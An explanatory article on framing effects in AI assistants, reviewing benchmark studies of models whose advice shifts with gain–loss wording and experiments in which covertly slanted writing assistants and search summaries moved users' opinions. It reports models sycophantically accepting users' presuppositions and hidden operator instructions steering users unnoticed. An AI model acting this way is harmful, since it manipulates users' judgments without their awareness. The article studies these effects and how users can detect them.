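# How an AI assistant's framing can shift a user's reasoning, whether training in logic protects against it, and how a user can detect it

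## What is a frame, and what exactly is being claimed about logic training?

Framing means presenting a question or its answer through a particular wording, order, selection of facts or built-in assumption. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how it shifts people's judgments, mainly with survey questions, news reports and campaign messages. AI assistants, the chat programs that answer questions in ordinary language, are a newer source of framed information with a large audience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Many people believe that those who have never studied formal logic are more easily swayed by framing.

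Suppose a student asks an assistant whether to quit a part-time job to prepare for an important exam, and quitting has a 60% chance of leading to a good result. The assistant could say that quitting has a 60% chance of a good result and frees twenty hours a week for study. It could also say that quitting has a 40% chance of bringing no good result and ends the student's wages next month. Both answers are true, but the first makes quitting look sensible and the second makes it look rash. The question and percentages come from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models give advice; the hours and wages are added for illustration.

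### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

The percentages in the two answers state the same fact, since each can be calculated from the other. The study hours and the lost wages are separate facts, and each answer mentions only one. Researchers distinguish equivalence frames, which are different descriptions of the same facts, such as "90% survive" and "10% die", from emphasis frames, which highlight some true considerations and leave out others. In both cases, a framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change of frame.

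Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication, the words and presentation a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of what matters in a situation. An assistant's answer contains only a frame in communication, so whether the user adopts that frame must be measured separately.

The best-known demonstration of an equivalence frame is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

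| Wording | The certain program | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 of saving nobody: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

Both rows offer the same certain program and the same gamble, because if 200 of 600 people live, the other 400 die. The gamble also has the same expected result as the certain program, with 1/3 × 600 = 200 people saved and 2/3 × 600 = 400 dead. Yet support for the certain program fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed.

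Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain program to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths. Four hundred deaths then feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to the certainty of 400. If v is the subjective value of an outcome, the two conditions are v(200) > ⅓ v(600) and v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600). The theory also holds that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight,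 which strengthens both preferences.

Each student in the main experiment saw only one version, so the 50-point gap is a difference between groups and does not show how many individuals would contradict themselves if they saw both. Tversky and Kahneman mention, without figures, that they also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians, which suggests that advanced education does not remove it. They did not compare people with and without training in logic. Researchers also dispute whether such a shift is an error, since listeners may learn something from a speaker's choice between "saved" and "die".

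Emphasis frames are harder to pin down because the versions state different facts. Druckman cites a study in which people tended to support government spending on the poor when researchers presented it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and tended to oppose it when they presented it as a cause of higher taxes. Both considerations are relevant, and a person who reads about only one of them has read nothing false. Question order can have a similar effect. In older surveys that Druckman describes, 36% of respondents would let Communist newspaper reporters into the United States when asked only that question, but 73% would when first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The question was worded the same way both times, but the earlier question had made respondents think about even-handedness.

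*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. Brugman argues that these are worth studying because politicians and journalists rarely just reword a single fact, and regularly highlight some aspects of an issue over others. An assistant's answer to the student is similarly selective, since it has room for only a few of many considerations. The student can calculate 40% from a stated 60%, but can't work out the missing wages from an answer that mentions only study hours.

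A frame can also enter through the question. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted and any direct answer accepts. If the student asks "How should I tell my boss that I am quitting?", the decision to quit is a presupposition, and an assistant that just writes a tactful letter does not examine that decision.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and what a logic course teaches

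Logicians have their own test for an answer that gives reasons. They treat an argument as a set of premises followed by a conclusion. A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true, and a sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. Magnus, Button and colleagues (2025), in *forall x*, a free university textbook, give these definitions in the chapter *The scope of logic*. The student's exam can illustrate how an argument fails each test. This one is invalid:

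> Everyone who passed the exam last year studied full time.
> You will study full time.
> Therefore you will pass.

Both premises could be true while the conclusion is false, because other people may have studied full time and failed. Logicians call such a case a counterexample, and one is enough to show that an argument is invalid. A small change to the first line repairs the reasoning and creates a different problem:

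> Everyone who studies full time passes the exam.
> You will study full time.
> Therefore you will pass.

Here the conclusion does follow from the premises, so the argument is valid, but it is unsound because the first premise is false of any exam that a full-time student has failed. Magnus and colleagues point out in *The scope of logic* that a critic can rebut an argument by showing either that it is invalid or that a premise is false, and that logic helps only with validity. A frame requires neither defect, and both answers to the student consist of true statements.

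A first course in formal logic may be more technical than people who recommend it as general mental training expect. The textbook *forall x* covers validity, translating English sentences into symbols, truth tables (which list every combination of true and false for the parts of a sentence), a logic for words such as "all" and "some", and rules for writing proofs. Richard Zach, who co-wrote the book, names three main skills in his description of his course *Logic I (Phil 279)*: putting English into a formal language, giving counterexamples and giving formal proofs. He tells students that it is a course in formal logic, not a course on how to think. Other teachers promise more. The syllabus for *Introduction to Formal Logic* at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro lists the critical evaluation of written and oral arguments among its outcomes, as well as translation into symbols.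 Only experiments can settle whether exercises in symbols produce that wider skill.

Statistics deals with arguments that a logic course largely leaves out. Consider the argument "It has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter." It is invalid, because a winter without snow is still possible, but its premise is a good reason to expect snow. Magnus and colleagues set aside the question of what makes such an inductive argument good. A statistics course addresses it by teaching how strongly a sample supports a conclusion and how to work with probabilities like the student's 60%.

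Critical thinking courses usually work with arguments in ordinary language, and they also cover whether premises are true. Gibbons and Kingsbury's *How to Think Critically* (2024) defines soundness as logicians do and returns to it in a later chapter on assessing truth. "Training in reasoning" can mean instruction in formal logic, statistics, argument analysis or critical thinking, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

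General intelligence is different again, a broad ability to learn and solve problems that people bring to a course whether or not the course improves it. The same is true of two related dispositions that psychologists often measure. Cognitive reflection is the disposition to question a first intuitive answer, and researchers measure it with short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Someone can score high on both without having studied logic.

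### Five claims in one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. This definition doesn't cover every case of framing, because a one-sided answer can sway the user even if every sentence in it is true. Some designers try to counter uncritical acceptance with cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before accepting advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first.

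The belief that logic training protects people from an assistant's framing combines five claims. Each needs its own test, because evidence for one may not support the next.

1. Assistants' answers carry frames. Researchers can test this on the answers alone. Zhang and colleagues put 240 decisions like the student's to seven language models, once with the chance of success and once with the matching chance of failure. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the wordings in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all of these changes were moves into or out of "uncertain"; a yes became a no, or the reverse, in only 0.6% of comparisons. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeating the same wording produced a different recommendation about 7% of the time, against 34% across wordings, so chance variation cannot account for the gap. Three raters who did not know which wording a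 model had received also judged that the answers to the failure wording made the action sound riskier, by 3.51 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. In this design the frame starts with the user and passes into the advice. Whether assistants add frames to neutral questions needs another test.

2. The frames move users' judgments. Here the measurement has to come from people. An experimenter can assign users at random to differently framed answers and compare what they decide. The disease problem shows an effect of this sort for a questionnaire in a classroom, but someone who talks to an assistant can ask a follow-up question or look elsewhere, and the effect might be smaller or larger.

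3. The frames move people without training more. The quantity that matters is the size of the shift in each group. If two framed answers pull untrained users 20 points apart and logic graduates 10, the claim holds. If both groups shift by 15 points it fails, however much their opinions differ overall. A test that sorts people by intelligence or cognitive reflection, and never asks what they have studied, measures something else.

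4. Training causes the difference. Students mostly choose whether to take logic, and those who choose it may already be more reflective than those who avoid it. A gap between graduates and everyone else could therefore exist before the first lecture. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to assign people to training at random, or at least to test a class and a similar comparison group before and after the course.

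5. Users can detect the frames. Tversky and Kahneman hold that people with a definite preference are normally unaware of other frames and of what those frames might do to it. A user can look for one with a mirrored question, which is the same question put a second time in the opposite wording, to see whether the answer changes. Detection does not always tell the user what to decide. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73% of 150 respondents made two separate choices that together were plainly worse than a combination open to them; when the researchers added up the outcomes for a new group of 86, every one of them picked the better combination. With the disease problem, they write, it is not obvious which preference a person should give up after seeing both versions.

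## How does an assistant's answer come to carry a frame?

A frame in an assistant's answer can come from the user's question, from how the model summarizes a text, or from instructions given by the company that runs the product. Most of the good evidence is about questions because they are the easiest to study. A researcher can change a few words in a question and keep everything else the same.

### The user's wording passes into the advice

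Recommendations changed in 32.4% of comparisons in FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the advice test by Zhang and colleagues. The test has 240 decisions, split equally among health care, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. The researchers gave each decision four possible chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and used a template to write the different versions. One decision is whether to put $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. When the chance of success is 20%, the gain version mentions a 20% chance that the investment "will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version mentions an 80% chance that it will not. A neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. That makes 240 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 prompts. Two reviewers checked that the gain and loss versions differed only in framing, and each model saw one version at a time.

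Of the 2,153 recommendations that changed when gain wording was replaced with loss wording, 92% moved one step toward "no". Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no", and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". A user who mentions the chance of failure therefore tends to get more discouraging advice, though the advice very rarely reverses completely. Human raters also found the answers to loss wording more directive, rating them 3.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.23 for gain wording. The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the models' own risk scores by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, and by 0.11 when it was 80%.

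GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of comparisons. The other six models ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4% for GPT-5, which did slightly worse than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini. The rankings shifted when the researchers rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and gave them to three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 22.8% in the main test to 32.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 32.6% to 14.1%. Some of that movement may come from the smaller set of decisions.

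Such a shift is not always a mistake, since someone who writes about the chance of failure may be worried about failing. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may properly vary when the user's preferences are unclear, and that consistent advice can still be bad. But a user who simply copied the failure rate from a leaflet would get the same discouraging answer, because the model receives only the sentence.

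Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the probability into a standard form that gives both figures, as in a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. Across the three models and 32 decisions, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. The standard form makes the gain and loss versions identical, and the remaining 6.7% is about the level of chance variation. The result therefore shows that removing a frame from the question removes it from the advice, but not that the models can disregard a frame that is present. The standard form also always puts the positive outcome first, and this comparison could not detect any effect of that order.

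In a more direct test of the models' own ability, the researchers told them to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, but the rate fell only to 22.8%. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reports more success with a longer procedure, in which a model considers the opposite wording, writes itself guidelines and then revises its first answer. On a test of social stereotypes, negatively worded questions brought out about twice as much bias as positively worded ones without the procedure, and using it cut that difference by 92%. The main tests used small open models, and the extra steps make every answer slower and more expensive.

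The shift can be far larger when the wording also changes whether the individual's survival or the group's comes first. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting dilemma in which everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A survive in any case, and people who choose B die if too few others join them. When the prompt described the choice in terms of the individual's survival, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it instead said that everyone survives if a majority chooses B, the figure rose to 68.8%. Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but they are not quite, because the second does not state outright that people who choose A are safe when A wins, or specify what happens in an exact tie. Part of the increase may therefore come from missing information. The models also had to answer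 with a single letter, unlike when they give ordinary advice.

### The model accepts what the question takes for granted

A model can accept a question's presupposition in its answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person who asked online how to become more fearless after some bad falls from a longboard and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o accepted the presupposition that less fear would be a good thing and offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, whereas a human replied that fear is a valuable friend.

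The researchers' ELEPHANT test measures what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. It checks, among other things, whether an answer adopts the assumptions in the question without challenging them. They collected 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered, put them to eight models, and had GPT-4o label all the answers. Models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers and humans in 60%. Many assumptions need no challenge, so the 90% is not an error rate. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 76%, still well above the human rate.

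Researchers often trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and developers reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. Cheng and colleagues checked this with 1,404 requests for personal advice from three collections of such comparisons. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and hedging than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Assistants may accept a framing simply because they do what users ask, and so tend to answer a "how" question by explaining how. The habit is also hard to remove. An instruction to challenge assumptions lowered GPT-4o's score for accepting the user's framing, but the researchers read the answers and found the challenges superficial and less helpful than those written by people.

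Requests for personal advice have no agreed correct answer, so ELEPHANT can't show whether a question's assumptions lead a model to a wrong one. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that have correct answers. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal specialists classed this as a question about courts. The researchers asked models to classify it, sometimes with a question that suggested a wrong answer ("Is this a consumer question?") and sometimes with an added premise, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the closed store.

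In one study, nine open models answered questions on law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice format, the models got 55–62% of neutral questions right. They averaged 70–90% when the framing favored the correct answer and 48–62% when it favored a wrong one. Leading questions without any added premise lowered accuracy most for small models. When these questions favored a wrong answer, Mistral 7B got 27.5% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 34.3%, while the larger Mistral 24B and Llama 3.1 70B got 54.5% and 61.0%.

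Kim and colleagues put more weight on a stricter score, which counts a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly. In the yes–no format, no model did this for any case. But each case has at least 54 yes–no versions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get a perfect score on only about 6% of cases (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). The models were right only 52–61% of the time in this format, little better than chance. The multiple-choice averages are better evidence of the effect. They still concern a milder influence than a genuine presupposition, because a model can answer "no" to "Is this a consumer question?" while accepting the question's terms, which it can't do with the student's question about how to tell the boss.

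Leading words can also sway models in simple arithmetic. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare how much time or money two people spent, or how often they did something. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". When one of these words appeared in the prompt, models became more likely to choose it. In the worst condition, a model answered "equal" in 94% of the problems where that was wrong, a mistake models rarely made with a neutral prompt. Letting the models write out their reasoning freely helped more than anything else tested. The six models date from 2025 or earlier.

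### A summary changes the emphasis

An assistant can give a framed answer even to a neutral question when it has to shorten a text. If a product review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a summary that draws mainly on the opening will make the product sound better than the reviewer thought it was.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examines four models' summaries of 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the models and both kinds of text. Most changes were to or from neutral, and flips between positive and negative were rare, at 2.2% or less in either direction. Interview summaries moved from negative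 to neutral in 9–13% of cases and from neutral to negative in 7–9%. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to play down praise.

To measure emphasis by position, the researchers divided each text into thirds and calculated how closely the summary resembled each third. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning much more than the middle.

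Both figures are imprecise counts of distortions. The model that assigned the labels makes mistakes, and a good summary should draw more on the opening when a text puts its main point there. The figures can also miss distortions, because tone is a crude measure of emphasis. A summary of the student's options could be neutral in tone and still leave out the lost wages. The models tested were old or small, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-3-mini, so the rates describe an earlier generation of assistants.

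### A developer or operator adds a slant

A company that offers an assistant can give the model instructions before the user's first message, and users don't normally see them. For example, a tutoring company could tell its assistant to bring up the benefits of full-time study whenever a student asks about quitting a job. The assistant could follow this instruction without saying anything false, and the student couldn't tell why the answer leaned toward quitting.

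There is little direct evidence on deliberate slant of this kind. The nearest measurement concerns the software and instructions that companies put between a model and the public. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the consumer app and the API. The API is the programming interface developers use, and it usually lacks the app's extra instructions. The prompts came from ELEPHANT's collection of posts to a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

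The apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times those of the API. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. Klem and Peters gave it each conflict twice, once from each side, and it cleared both parties in 43% of the conflicts in the app and 82.3% through the API. They also describe an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o praised users less in the ChatGPT app than through the API. So the layer around a model can make it more or less flattering, depending on the product.

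The comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions, because apps may also add memory and safety filters or route a question to a different version of the model. It does expose a weakness in research on framing, which often tests models through an API rather than an app. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies in which 96% relied mainly on API access. Zhang and colleagues also used an API for most of their seven models, so their 32.4% figure may not hold for people who use the same models in an app.

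### Which frames remain in current models?

Gain–loss wording may matter less in newer models, at least for choices that can be settled by arithmetic. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models chose between gambles with stated payoffs. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, were largely insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive to gains and losses than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. Matched pairs of open models, one trained in mathematical reasoning and one not, differed in the same way, which makes that training a plausible cause.

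Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the steady group in this study, yet it changed its recommendation in about a third of comparisons in the main FRAMEBENCH-HPS test. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, and a model that calculates this can ignore the wording. The student's decision can't be calculated this way, because a good exam result has no assigned numerical value. Ge and colleagues also made the models pick one of two gambles, so the models could not switch to "uncertain". Gemini 2.5 Pro was also steady in FRAMEBENCH-HPS if we count only direct reversals between yes and no, which occurred at a rate of 0.21%.

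The consistency score that Ge and colleagues use is another reason for caution, because a model gets full marks for picking the opposite option in the loss version. That makes sense if the loss version turns possible winnings into equal losses, but then it is a different gamble, not a new description of the same one. In the disease problem, the outcomes stay the same, so a consistent person would pick the same program both times.

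Models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still show large framing effects on problems like that one. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether more information would reduce these effects. They wrote gain and loss versions of four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each with a safe option and a gamble. Models either chose without extra information or could first open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects. The table gives the framing gap, the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

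| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every gap shrank when models could read two cards. Chandramouli and Gernand decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two met that standard. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as they read more cards.

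The content of the cards may also explain part of the improvement. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so a model that leaned toward gambling under loss wording mostly read reasons not to. That would narrow the gap even if the model were just as sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed between the no-card and two-card versions. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the "400 people will die" version of the outbreak scenario. That version closely resembles the textbook disease problem and may have been familiar from training.

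In a version of the same test, 198 students participated. Among students who opened no more than one card, choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss scenarios. Among those who opened more, there was no clear difference. This is weak evidence that reading the cards helped, because the students chose how many to read and each topic appeared in only one wording.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help most where a calculation can correct for the frame, as with gambles or the comparisons of time and money. It offers less protection against a presupposition, since no calculation can settle whether the longboarder ought to be more fearless. Klem and Peters give a recent example from DeepSeek. When someone asked whether it was wrong to dislike a best friend's closeness to an ex-boyfriend, DeepSeek adopted the user's view of the friend and replied that the friend was breaking an unspoken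 code.

Emphasis frames are the least likely to disappear, because every answer has to leave something out. The evidence on them is also the oldest, since the only rates here for summaries come from models that are now several generations old. The evidence on gain–loss wording in advice is more recent, and there Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the newest models in these tests, still changed their recommendation in about 23% of comparisons.

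## Do the assistant's frames change what people think?

Tests on models measure only the model's answer, and a framed answer may not change what a reader thinks. An experiment to isolate the effect of framing on people would vary only the wording, for example by giving half the students the 60% version of the advice about quitting and the other half the 40% version. Most of the best-known experiments with AI text instead compare people who saw text slanted to one side with people who saw no AI text, so a difference may come from the text's arguments as well as its frame.

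### Writing with a slanted assistant

Several of these experiments use writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people in the United States were asked to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made one group's assistant argue that social media is good for society and the other group's argue that it is bad.

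Judges labeled each sentence of the posts. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. This alone is weak evidence that opinions changed, because paid participants may accept a suggestion just to finish sooner, and the fastest writers did lean furthest toward the assistant's side.

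A survey after the writing task gives better evidence. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of the people whose assistant had favored it. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (d = 0.22 and 0.19), which is small by the usual standards of psychology. The 10-point difference is also far smaller than the 50-point gap in the disease problem, though people already have opinions about social media, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's two programs.

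The design doesn't separate the effect of framing from the effect of argument, because the assistant gave people reasons they might not have thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new reasons explain the whole effect. The posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas if arguments had gradually persuaded people, their posts should have shifted toward that view as they wrote. This inference is weak, because the first suggestion could already contain a good argument.

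Some of the same researchers later ran a larger version with the control that this one lacked. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardized tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favor the tests. A third read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered questions about standardized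 testing and several unrelated topics, which helped to hide the purpose of the study.

People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The fixed list of the assistant's arguments moved people less, so the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Something about meeting them in the middle of writing a sentence adds to their effect.

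The extra effect isn't necessarily due to framing. Both groups saw one-sided material, but one group saw it before writing and the other saw it while writing. To isolate the effect of framing, the researchers would have had to deliver the material to both groups in the same way and change only its emphasis or wording.

Psychologists have long known that writing in favor of a view can move the writer toward it. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the assistant's influence to this effect, but it does not easily explain why opinions also shifted among the participants who had the assistant and accepted none of its words, about 30% of those who had it.

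These participants chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the refusers began further from the assistant's view, and comparing them with the control group understates how far they moved. Reading a suggestion without accepting it may therefore be enough to shift a person's view. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

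To account for people's starting opinions, the second experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Compared with each person's earlier answer, opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, but they did not move in the control group.

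Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view". The assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. A participant who read this suggestion, even without accepting it, encountered a reason and a disputed legal claim as well as a choice of words.

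The slant in both projects was also stronger than users should expect from an ordinary product. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The researchers had inserted a reminder of that side just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow a writer who disagreed. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines a similar opinionated assistant, notes that most autocomplete products claim to avoid overt political content, but that any assistant still has to select which framings, examples or arguments to offer. The results are therefore best read as evidence of what a company could do by slanting its assistant on purpose. The method takes little effort, since a line or two of hidden instructions was enough.

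How long the effect lasts is unknown. Both projects measured opinions soon after the writing and never again. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but pointed out that participants used the assistant only once, while people use real products repeatedly.

### Did people notice, and did a warning help?

According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those who used the slanted assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

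In the 2023 experiment, the assistant's slant was evidently harder to notice when it matched what the participant already believed. When the assistant took the participant's side, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When it took the other side, 30% disagreed, though more than half still thought they were. Of the participants it sided with, 34% agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking, compared with about 20% of those it argued against.

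These figures probably overstate how unaware people were. A question that combines "reasonable" and "balanced" has no good answer for someone who finds a suggestion reasonable but one-sided. The answers about influence are also hard to judge, because an average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by a full point and the rest didn't move at all. In that case, many of those who denied any influence were right. The experiments do establish that users' views shifted as a group while few users reported it, so a company that relied on complaints to discover a slant in its assistant would receive very few.

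In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither step reduced the shift, although telling people should have helped if they were moved because they didn't notice the bias. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who worked on both projects, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, adding that nothing had helped.

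This surprised the researchers, who had expected the warning to work because similar steps have had some success against misinformation. The experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one. A possible explanation is that people who know a source is biased still don't know how far to correct for it. A writer who has just read a plausible argument against the death penalty still remembers it after learning that the assistant was set to produce it, and may still find it convincing. However, warnings did reduce errors in a classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

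### Summaries above the search results

Search engines now often place an AI summary above the list of results, and a summary can't include everything. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) came closer than the writing experiments to testing the effect of selection alone. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Every page listed four results on the benefits, four on the harms and four neutral ones, in random order. The control group saw only the list. The other groups also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, written by GPT-4o to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

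The summaries used only the headlines and snippets already on the page, so in principle everyone had access to the same information. A person who saw the summary of raw milk's benefits could find its claims about allergies and digestion in the list of results, next to results about the dangers.

The table gives the average shift toward the summary's side, compared with the control group, on six-point scales.

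| What the researchers measured | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (good or bad, harmful or beneficial, foolish or wise) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to do it oneself | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| View of a related policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Both kinds of summary changed attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. But the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant for any of the three measures, so we can't conclude that warnings of harm are more powerful.

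The comparison with the control group still mixes the effect of which facts were selected with the effect of having an AI summary at all. Comparing the two summaries with each other removes the second effect, since both groups had a summary of the same length. The attitudes of people who saw the benefits and people who saw the harms differed by about 0.77 points (0.375 + 0.398), or half a standard deviation. Few results on AI text and opinion come closer to measuring an emphasis effect.

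The experiment did not test emphasis alone. Any participant who read the summary but skipped the list learned only one side's facts, so the summary gave that person new information. Reading times were about the same with and without a summary, but they don't show which part of the page people read. Some of the material was also false, and the researchers corrected the false material at the end.

Changing the summary's position is a purer test because the text stays the same. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top, by 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though only the difference for harms was significant on its own. With the text held fixed, position explained only about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes, compared with about 5% for the presence of a summary. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

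As in the writing experiments, participants answered right after seeing the page, and the median time for the whole study was under five minutes. They had not chosen the question, and they couldn't click on a result to read further. The summaries were also more slanted than the ordinary ones Alessa and colleagues examined, which rarely reversed the tone of a text. A milder slant would presumably have a smaller effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

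### Summaries of product reviews

In the first version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone in a summary affects the reader. They later tested this by recruiting 70 people to read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews and in 84% after reading the summaries. The university's announcement, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

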